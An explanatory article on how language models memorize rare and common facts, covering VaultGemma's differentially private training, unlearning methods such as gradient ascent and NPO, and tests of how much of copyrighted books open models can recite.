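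Results are less tidy for facts that occur naturally in text. In *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues labeled the people, places and other subjects in all of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They trained models on the text and tested one with a billion parameters every 20,000 training steps. The number of passages that mention both parts of a fact predicted correct answers better than the number that mention either part, or the number of visits to the Wikipedia pages.

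Frequency didn't fully determine which facts the model learned, though. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts it encountered more than 1,000 times between tests and learned 8% of those it encountered ten times or fewer. Among the frequent facts, it did better on those whose parts appeared more often under their actual names than as "he" or "the 47th president".

### Do larger models learn rarer facts?

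By extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 600,000 times as many as the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from 2026. When Gottesman and colleagues increased the size of small models from 170 million to one billion parameters, accuracy improved on facts with at least 100 relevant passages but barely changed on rarer ones.

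Much larger models do better at recalling less prominent papers. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

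For 16 of the models, they fitted a formula that scores recall from 0 to 1:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many papers. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores.

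Large gaps still remain. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The number of papers is a stand-in for the number of training documents, which the researchers couldn't count. Larger models may also have had better training data, so size may not be the only reason they do better.

A model can also learn part of a record. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked 100 references generated by GPT-4.1 and found that 15 were entirely correct, 17 were invented and 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong. The model got titles and first authors right for papers with relatively few citations, but journal names and page numbers only for papers with far more. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the uneven recall of personal details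 in Hubble.

All of these tests treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether a model might instead have stored the fact but failed to recall it. To check whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the fact with the same text provided. To check recall, they asked questions without the article, in different wordings and in both directions.

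GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the leading models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall about 26% to 34%, and even with it they missed 11% to 12%. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most visited.

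In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. So larger models seem to learn rarer facts, and Kandpal's forecast now looks much too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

A fact on a rarely visited Wikipedia page may still appear in many training documents, and developers probably give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Calderon and colleagues didn't count how often the training data mentioned each fact, so their results don't show that a model would learn a phone number from a single club newsletter.

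Their results make the removal experiments harder to interpret, because those experiments mostly relied on short questions without context. Some of the rare facts that seemed to be missing from Kandpal's first model may have been stored but hard to recall. A company that deletes pages, retrains its model and tests it with a plain question could likewise conclude wrongly that a fact is gone. The model may fail to answer that question but still produce the fact when a user pastes in the beginning of an article or lets it reason first.

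## VaultGemma, a model trained so that no single sequence matters

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. During training, its developers limited how much any one piece of text could change the model. This approach differs from retraining in response to deletion requests, where a company has to know which pages to delete and can act only after someone complains.

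According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles that it used for Gemma 2, an ordinary model. Google divided this text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words each, and the limit on influence applies to each sequence.

### What differential privacy promises

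The limit is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical standard that dates from 2006. It compares the results of training on a collection with the results of training on the same collection minus one sequence:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

D is the full collection, D′ is the collection without the sequence, and M is the randomized training procedure. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that answer a certain question with a certain phone number. The inequality must hold for every sequence and every S, and also with D and D′ swapped. Since M(D′) is the retrained model, the standard requires the original model to be close to the one produced by deleting any one sequence and training again.

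Epsilon (ε) limits how much one sequence can change the probability of any training result. At zero, the probability can't change at all, and the model can't learn anything from its data. VaultGemma's epsilon is at most 2, so one sequence can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance added to that limit, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe as a margin of error. VaultGemma's delta is at most about one in nine billion.

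Suppose the woman's newsletter fits in one sequence, and a model that never trained on it would guess her seven-digit phone number correctly one time in ten million. VaultGemma could then give the right number at most about 7.4 times in ten million. This limit holds whatever anyone later does with the finished model, as long as they don't go back to the training data.

The same factor offers less protection for facts that are easy to guess. If a model trained without the page would name the woman's home town correctly 10% of the time, VaultGemma could name it correctly up to 74% of the time and still satisfy the inequality.

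Differential privacy allows a study to reveal what a collection shows as a whole. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance may then cost more, but this would happen whether or not he took part, so by this standard the study hasn't leaked his information. Similarly, a model can learn that Paris is in France without depending on any one travel blog.

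### Clipping and noise

VaultGemma's developers used an algorithm called DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016). Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of text, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of sequences.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each sequence.
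3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed length C, keeping its direction. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

In symbols, clipping replaces each gradient g with

$$\frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)}$$

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1 and only two parameters, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is already short enough and stays the same.

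Without clipping, an unusual page with a very large gradient could affect the model far more than an ordinary one, and no fixed amount of noise would be certain to hide it. Clipping limits the length of every gradient, so the developers can calculate how much noise they need. Choosing batches at random also helps, because nobody can tell from the finished model which steps used a particular sequence.

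VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of about 0.614 times the clipping length, which is the largest contribution one sequence can make to a step. The noise still hides a lone sequence because noise is added at every step, while the sequence appears in only a few batches.

A rough calculation compares one sequence's contribution with the noise. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one was in a batch about four times on average. If a sequence always pushed the parameters in the same direction, at the full clipped length, its pushes would add up to about 4 clipping lengths over the whole run. The noise partly cancels from step to step, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194 clipping lengths.

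| Sequences pushing in the same direction | Total push | Typical total noise in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 194 |
| 50 | 200 | 194 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 194 |

Each extra sequence that supports a fact strengthens the combined update toward learning it, while the noise added during training stays the same, so the model can learn a fact from 10,000 pages but hardly anything from one.

The calculation doesn't mean that VaultGemma learns a fact after 50 mentions, because gradients change as the model learns, gradients from pages that mention the same fact only partly align, and later training can correct some of the noise.

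Large batches reduce the noise per sequence, but they use computation that could have gone into a larger model. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at different noise levels to find the best compromise. For the same computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher epsilon.

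### The guarantee for k copies

The guarantee for one sequence also sets a limit for several copies of it. The derivation is simplest under pure differential privacy, where delta is zero. Start with the full collection D₀ and remove the copies one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on, up to Dₖ, which has none left. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the factors multiply:

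$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{2\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_k) \in S]$$

For k copies, epsilon becomes k times epsilon. These are the largest factors by which the copies together can raise the probability of any result:

| Copies | With epsilon 1 | With epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
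| 7 | 1,100 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

No probability can exceed 1, so a factor of 22,000 is no protection at all for a result that already had a one-in-1,000 chance.

VaultGemma's delta isn't zero, and it grows with the number of copies as well. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives the formula, which multiplies delta by

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

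With VaultGemma's settings, the allowance is under 1% for ten copies but over 100% for 13. The inequality then allows any probability, so the guarantee has no effect.

Even a page that exists only once on the web can be repeated in the training data, because Google included better sources more often. The *VaultGemma* report states that a single document could appear up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence, so if the newsletter appeared seven times, the limit on the one-in-ten-million phone number would rise to about 12%.

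That is the most the guarantee allows, and the real probability is likely far lower. In the rough calculation above, seven copies give a total push of only about 29, against noise of 194. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) also proves that epsilon and delta can't describe a group's protection exactly, so these limits are probably looser than necessary.

### One sequence is not one document

Sequence boundaries have little to do with who wrote the text or who it is about. The software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a short newsletter might share a sequence with a recipe or span two sequences.

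A 100,000-word novel would fill about 130 sequences. A sentence that appears only once in the novel still has the full protection given to a single sequence, as long as it isn't quoted elsewhere in the training data. But the guarantee doesn't protect the main character's name, because it appears in nearly all 130 sequences. The same applies to a person whose name and employer appear on dozens of pages.

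In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". They add that VaultGemma can generally provide the information if it occurs in many sequences. This type of training is therefore little help to the developer worried about nerve agents, because ordinary chemistry is in a great many sequences.

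### Zero memorized passages, or 7.6%

Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data. None of the model's continuations matched the original exactly or came within 10% of it by number of edits. The same type of test had found some memorization in every ordinary Gemma model.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that random samples mostly contain text that occurs once, which models rarely recite anyway. They chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and that had only one possible continuation in it. They also excluded passages that simply repeat themselves. These are the shares of the 14,460 passages that each model completed exactly:

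| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 10.7% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

VaultGemma can recite repeated text, though less often than the ordinary models. Gemma 2 was trained on the same data but is twice as large, which probably explains some of the difference. In one example, VaultGemma completed the second half of a long random-looking code, which it could hardly have done by predicting ordinary language. Some of the other passages may have been predictable, and Diwan and colleagues didn't run a comparison with text from outside the training data.

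These results don't contradict the guarantee, which gives weak protection to a passage with five copies and none to one with 13. They are harder to reconcile with Google's test, in which VaultGemma completed none of the samples. If one in 1,000 of those samples had been as easy to recite as the Pile passages, VaultGemma should have completed about 76. The most likely explanation is that such passages are rarer than that in Google's data, since Diwan and colleagues looked for text that models can recite.

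They also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Mark is". Two of the answers matched details they found online about real people, including an employee of Westminster City Council in London. They couldn't check whether, or how often, these details appeared in the training data, and caution that the matches aren't clear evidence of memorization.

### What the protection costs

The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

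| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a given text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. In the table, VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts, and least on BoolQ, which supplies the relevant text. One would expect this pattern if the noise mainly erased facts that few sequences support. But Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

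*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which trained on the same data. Each model wrote articles from Wikipedia titles, and software split the text into claims and checked them against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2, which was released before any of these Wikipedia articles existed, scored 39.1%. On these topics, VaultGemma seems to have gained almost nothing from articles that were probably in its training data. The software sometimes disagreed with human readers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

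A model that hasn't learned a fact may still give a confident wrong answer. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned another model with differential privacy, it spread its probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A privately trained model that doesn't know the woman's phone number could easily make one up.

They also tested how often a model must train on a fact to learn it. They trained a small GPT-2 model on made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places, going through the data 15 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it didn't learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total.

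VaultGemma has a much lower epsilon and can still state many facts, so these counts don't apply to it. The invented facts came to only 580 statements per pass, far too few to outweigh the noise, whereas VaultGemma combines half a million sequences at every step.

VaultGemma still seems to be the main example of a language model trained with this protection from the start. As of October 2026, the recent entries in Google Research's list of posts on *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* included no successor.

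### Protecting a person instead of a sequence

Differential privacy can also protect everything one person contributed. D and D′ then differ by all of that person's text, and the training software clips the combined effect of that text instead of each sequence's gradient. The guarantee is the same whether the person wrote one message or 5,000.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) presents the first language model trained with this protection and reports no significant loss of accuracy when the dataset was large enough. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that later work on fine-tuning mostly went back to protecting single records, and tests methods for protecting whole users instead.

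*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters on emails from the energy company Enron, protecting each user's emails as a unit. With epsilon at 1, choosing a better mix of public text for the earlier training reduced the model's perplexity on the emails (its error in predicting them) by about 13%.

This protection covers only the emails. The *VaultGemma* report warns that private fine-tuning can't erase what a model memorized earlier, so anyone whose details were also in the public text remains exposed.

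User-level protection, which covers all of a person's text, also requires a record of who wrote what. An email provider has that record, and Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection would be the better choice for such data. A collection of web pages usually doesn't. Also, the author of a text often isn't the person whose privacy is at stake. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) describes an Enron employee who emailed his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. If the software groups emails by sender, the number counts as the husband's data. The guarantee still covers the number because he is the only sender, but it would weaken with each additional person who sent it.

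The same paper argues that information can remain secret no matter how many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Even with user-level protection, a model trained on their emails could have learned what the investigation was about, because so many of them wrote about it.

The woman didn't write the club newsletter, so how well grouping text by author would protect her phone number depends on how many people published it. If the club's secretary wrote every issue, all the issues would count as one contribution, and the number would be better protected than under VaultGemma, which counts each sequence separately. But if a dozen members had each posted the number on their own pages, those pages would count as a dozen contributions.

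## Rare and common facts unlearned after training

Protection like VaultGemma's has to be part of training from the start. A company asked to delete content from an ordinary model that is already trained must either retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the content. Three unlearning methods tested in Hubble damaged neighboring records. Wei and colleagues had inserted every text to be forgotten 256 times, so their test couldn't show whether rare content is easier to remove.

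### Raising the loss on one set and holding it down on another

To make a model unlearn something, a company prepares two sets of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, such as questions about the woman's phone number with the right answer. The retain set holds what it should keep, such as questions about other people. The software then trains the model further to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

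L_retain is the ordinary training loss, so keeping it low keeps the model accurate on the retain set. α sets the weight of L_retain. Unlearning methods differ mainly in L_forget.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the ordinary loss, so training makes the right answer less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps improving as the answer's probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. This further training can damage other abilities long after the answer has stopped appearing. Adding a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should still know, helps. But *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami et al., 2025) reports that combining forgetting and retention in one loss often makes training unstable and still harms the knowledge a company wants to keep.

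Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It uses the ratio r between the answer's current probability and its probability before unlearning. With the setting that Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) chose in *The Silence of the Facts*, the loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = 2\log(1 + r)$$

Its slope, 2r/(1 + r), measures how strongly the method pushes down the answer's log-probability, where r is the answer's current probability divided by its old value. The slope starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent. It falls to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its old value, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth.

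SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimization (NPO) that doesn't need the original model for comparison. Refusal training instead teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

### Biographies repeated ten times as often

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) point out that most unlearning research treats the fact that Montreal is in Canada the same way as the first author's phone number. To test whether a fact's frequency matters, they generated biographies of 10,000 invented people, with details such as their birthday, university and employer, along with 60,000 questions about them.

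They trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies but only on the questions about half of the people. A sixth of the people formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others', in varying wordings. Another sixth formed a low-count group. After training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and scored around 80% on questions they had never trained on.

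The forget set then contained only questions about one detail, such as the employer, for one of the two groups. After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored well below 20% on these questions for both groups, so unlearning seemed to work equally well. But when Krishnan and colleagues gave the model the start of a biography and let it fill in the employer, it scored about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the other. SimNPO produced a similar pattern, and the high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size.

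The models went through the data 100 times, so they trained on each low-count person roughly 100 times and each high-count person roughly 1,000 times. The experiment therefore compares well-learned facts with very well-learned ones, and even the low-count biographies were not as rare as a club newsletter would be in ordinary training data.

### Why completion suggests suppression

A model retrained without someone's biographies could only guess the person's employer. A model that fills in the employer correctly must still have the information in its parameters, even if it answers a direct question wrongly. Refusal training was the most extreme case, with biography completion never falling below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues think the model memorized "I don't know" as the reply to the direct questions.

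The gap between answering questions and completing biographies also widened as the models got larger. That is a bad sign for commercial models, although even the largest model tested here was far smaller than those.

Part of the gap may exist because the forget set contained only questions. A company could add the openings of biographies, but it can't list every way of asking for a fact. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model passed standard tests of forgetting but did worse when researchers changed the questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) attributes an "illusion of forgetting" to information that remains in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a word.

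### Real facts in OLMo

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, using questions about capitals, book authors, and assorted Wikipedia facts. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts appeared within 200 tokens of each other, a stricter version of the mention count. They then tried to unlearn 100 facts from either the top or the bottom third by this count. The median count in the top third was at least 100 times that in the bottom third.

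The tests used reworded questions and a prompt that asked whether an answer was true or false. When unlearning did equal damage to other abilities, scores on both tests fell further for rare facts than for common ones. The model either kept more of the common facts on the reworded questions or lost them there while still scoring above 99% on the true-or-false prompt.

Famous capitals differ from obscure ones in more than how often they appear, so this comparison alone wouldn't prove that frequency is the cause. The biography experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the frequencies themselves.

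### Facts sorted by popularity

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in it. Borisiuk and colleagues used Wikipedia page views instead. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions sorted by monthly views of the subject's page. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the questions until it answered nearly all of them correctly, then tried to make it unlearn either the least popular 10% of the facts or the most popular 10%.

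The scores measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0 to 1. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain set, and RMU is one of the methods that disrupted internal representations in Hubble:

| Method | Rare facts to forget | Other facts, after unlearning rare ones | Popular facts to forget | Other facts, after unlearning popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
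| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. With the same settings, gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones. With gradient ascent, the model lost 0.72 points on other facts for every point of forgetting when the removed facts were popular, compared with 0.36 when they were rare. With NPO, the losses were almost the same, at 0.27 and 0.26.

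Because of fine-tuning, UNLamb compares new knowledge with old as well as rare facts with popular ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the least popular 15%. It therefore learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning, just before the researchers tried to remove them, but had known many of the popular ones since its original training.

Unlearning also went wrong easily in the experiments. One model, asked for the capital of France, answered "LaBaguette". Another gave the atomic number of hassium as "coffee coffee!!!!". When gradient ascent targeted the rarest 15% of facts, doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) lowered the score on those facts from 0.941 to 0.021, but also lowered the score on everything else from 0.985 to 0.038.

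Borisiuk and colleagues suggest adapting the learning rate or the choice of method to a fact's popularity. This could prevent some of the worst damage, but researchers would still need a test that distinguishes removing a fact from suppressing it. UNLamb didn't include a test like the biography completions.

### Facts from original training and facts from fine-tuning

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, separates the effect of a fact's popularity from the effect of fine-tuning. It uses a second benchmark, DUET, which an earlier abstract, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, called DUAL. DUET has 28,600 questions, all of which Llama 3.1 8B could already answer at least roughly without fine-tuning. The researchers ranked the facts by how many Wikipedia language editions and sister sites link to their subjects and answers. They then unlearned either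 the least popular or the most popular 5% of facts about cities, both from the original model and from a copy fine-tuned on the questions.

These are the results for NPO, with another language model judging whether the answers were right:

| Model and facts to forget | Accuracy on those facts, before and after | Accuracy on other facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original, rare | 0.584, 0.349 | 0.839, 0.745 |
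| Original, popular | 0.915, 0.793 | 0.839, 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.773, 0.521 | 0.862, 0.828 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.862, 0.276 | 0.862, 0.683 |

In the original model, popular facts lost about half as much accuracy as rare ones, which fits the results from OLMo. In the fine-tuned model, popular facts lost more than twice as much as rare ones. The same reversal occurred with gradient ascent and gradient difference. It did not hold at lower learning rates, where popular facts were harder to unlearn in the fine-tuned model too. Still, a benchmark that fine-tunes a model before unlearning could mislead a company about which facts will be hard to remove from its own model.

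Borisiuk and colleagues also report that unlearning made the original model better at popular facts, as if it had relearned them. They base this on word overlap, which rose from 0.766 to 0.922 with NPO. But the judge's accuracy score fell by 12 points in the same test, so the higher overlap may mostly reflect a change in how the model worded its answers.

They recommend fine-tuning a model on the unwanted facts before unlearning them, because this made forgetting steadier. The fine-tuning may have made the facts easier to suppress in that question format without removing what the model had learned earlier. DUET's main tests can't rule this out.

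Many unlearning tests cover only facts added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text, six of which relied on such facts, usually about invented people. When Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones, NPO removed most of the fine-tuned knowledge within one pass through the forget set, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly.

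They also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. If a model learned a fact in fine-tuning, the company can go back to the copy it saved beforehand and lose nothing that copy knew. No such copy exists for a fact from the original training. Let γ be the amount by which the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall. Under their assumptions, the score on other knowledge then falls by at least

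$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants. The first term grows with the square of γ, so when it dominates, twice as much forgetting has at least four times the minimum cost. The result describes knowledge that is entangled with other knowledge. It may say little about a phone number, which is connected to almost nothing else.

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, measured a much larger drop in general performance in LLaVA, a picture-and-text model with 13 billion parameters. Unlearning 50 invented people from its fine-tuning reduced its score on a general test by at most about 10%, while unlearning 20 celebrities it had learned about before fine-tuning reduced the score by more than 90%.

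The source of the knowledge probably doesn't fully explain this difference. For the invented people, Kawakami and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They don't list the celebrity experiment among those that used LoRA, so unlearning may have changed far more of the model in that experiment. In the DUET experiments, which all used LoRA, scores on two general tests changed by no more than 3%, even for the original model.

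Kawakami and colleagues also split the 50 invented people into five groups and unlearned one group after another. By the end, the model had lost nearly all of its general ability. Deletion requests arrive one at a time, but a company using these methods would do better to collect them and process them together, always starting from the original model.

### Which facts are hardest to unlearn?

Research on memorization seems to suggest the opposite. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) ranked training images by Feldman's memorization score and treated the highest-scoring ones, which tend to be atypical, as the hardest for a classifier to forget. Similarly, for language models, *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that, in most cases, personal data from rare groups leaked at least 20% more after unlearning,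 as measured by membership inference.

Some of the conflict comes from two meanings of "memorized". A passage that a model can recite usually has many copies in the training data, while a text with a high counterfactual memorization score usually has few. Krishnan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-Neo in which passages the model could recite were hard to unlearn. Many of those passages probably had many copies, so that result may well support their own finding about frequency. Tang and Khanna used "memorized" in the counterfactual sense.

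Much of the remaining conflict comes from what unlearning is supposed to achieve. If the model should match one retrained without a document, the required change is the difference between the two models' predictions, which is what counterfactual memorization measures. If the model should stop stating a fact, the required change is however much it takes to make the answer unlikely. With invented probabilities for the right answer, and one page deleted in each case:

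| Fact | Probability now | After retraining without the page | Drop needed to match the retrained model | Drop needed to get below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone number on one page | 0.40 | Almost 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| A poet's birthplace on 20 pages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Paris is in France | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |

Whether the phone number or the Paris fact is harder to unlearn depends on the goal. For the phone number, matching the retrained model and stopping the model from giving the number require nearly the same change. For the Paris fact, matching the retrained model requires no change, but stopping the model from naming France requires a larger change than either goal does for the phone number.

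According to *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced SimNPO, NPO pushes weakly memorized examples too far from the retrained model's behavior and doesn't push strongly memorized ones far enough. *DUSK* (2025) tests unlearning methods on sets of documents that contain both shared and unique facts. After unlearning one set, a model should lose that set's unique facts but keep the shared ones. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the documents' wording, but they often failed to remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

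The choice of goal doesn't explain everything, though. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to remove what a model had learned from all of a person's biographies, not just one. A model retrained without any of them wouldn't know the employer, so both goals would require a large change for both rare and frequent biographies. The frequent ones were still harder to unlearn, even though the models had completed both kinds almost perfectly before unlearning.

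Making a model stop stating a fact can also require removing other facts. A model that has unlearned that Ann is Ben's sister can still work it out if it retains the fact that they have the same parents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents DUMIC, a method that looks for such supporting facts and unlearns them too. In a test on Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers compared DUMIC with ordinary unlearning, using 236 examples for each. With one version of the unlearning method NPO, DUMIC raised the forgetting score from 0.716 to 0.883 but lowered the score for preserving nearby knowledge from 0.924 to 0.891. DUMIC improved forgetting with all five unlearning methods tested, but it preserved less nearby knowledge each time.

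## A famous book and well-known song lyrics that rights holders want out

A publisher that wants *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* removed from a model can name the book exactly, but the training data may contain it in many forms. Some are full copies, including ones in collections of pirated books. Blogs quote favorite lines, study guides summarize the chapters, and a vast number of pages discuss the characters, the films or the author. How much a company would have to delete depends on what the publisher wants the model to lose.

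### How much of the book models can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

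Instead of checking only a model's single most likely continuation, Cooper and colleagues calculated how often it would produce the right one. They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the book's token at position t, given all the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, the model will produce the whole continuation about once in 200 attempts, compared with about once in 70,000 at 80% per token. A passage counted as extractable if p, the probability of the whole continuation, was at least 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

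They repeated this every ten characters through each book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable continuation. These are some of the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Trained on Books3? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Not disclosed | 58.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 36.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Not disclosed | 21.5% |
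| DeepSeek V1 67B | Not disclosed | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 3.0% |
| Phi 4 | No | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 0.5% |
| Pythia 12B | Yes | 0.4% |

These scores don't seem to come from lucky guesses. When Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained, the only extractable passages were copyright notices and quotations from older sources.

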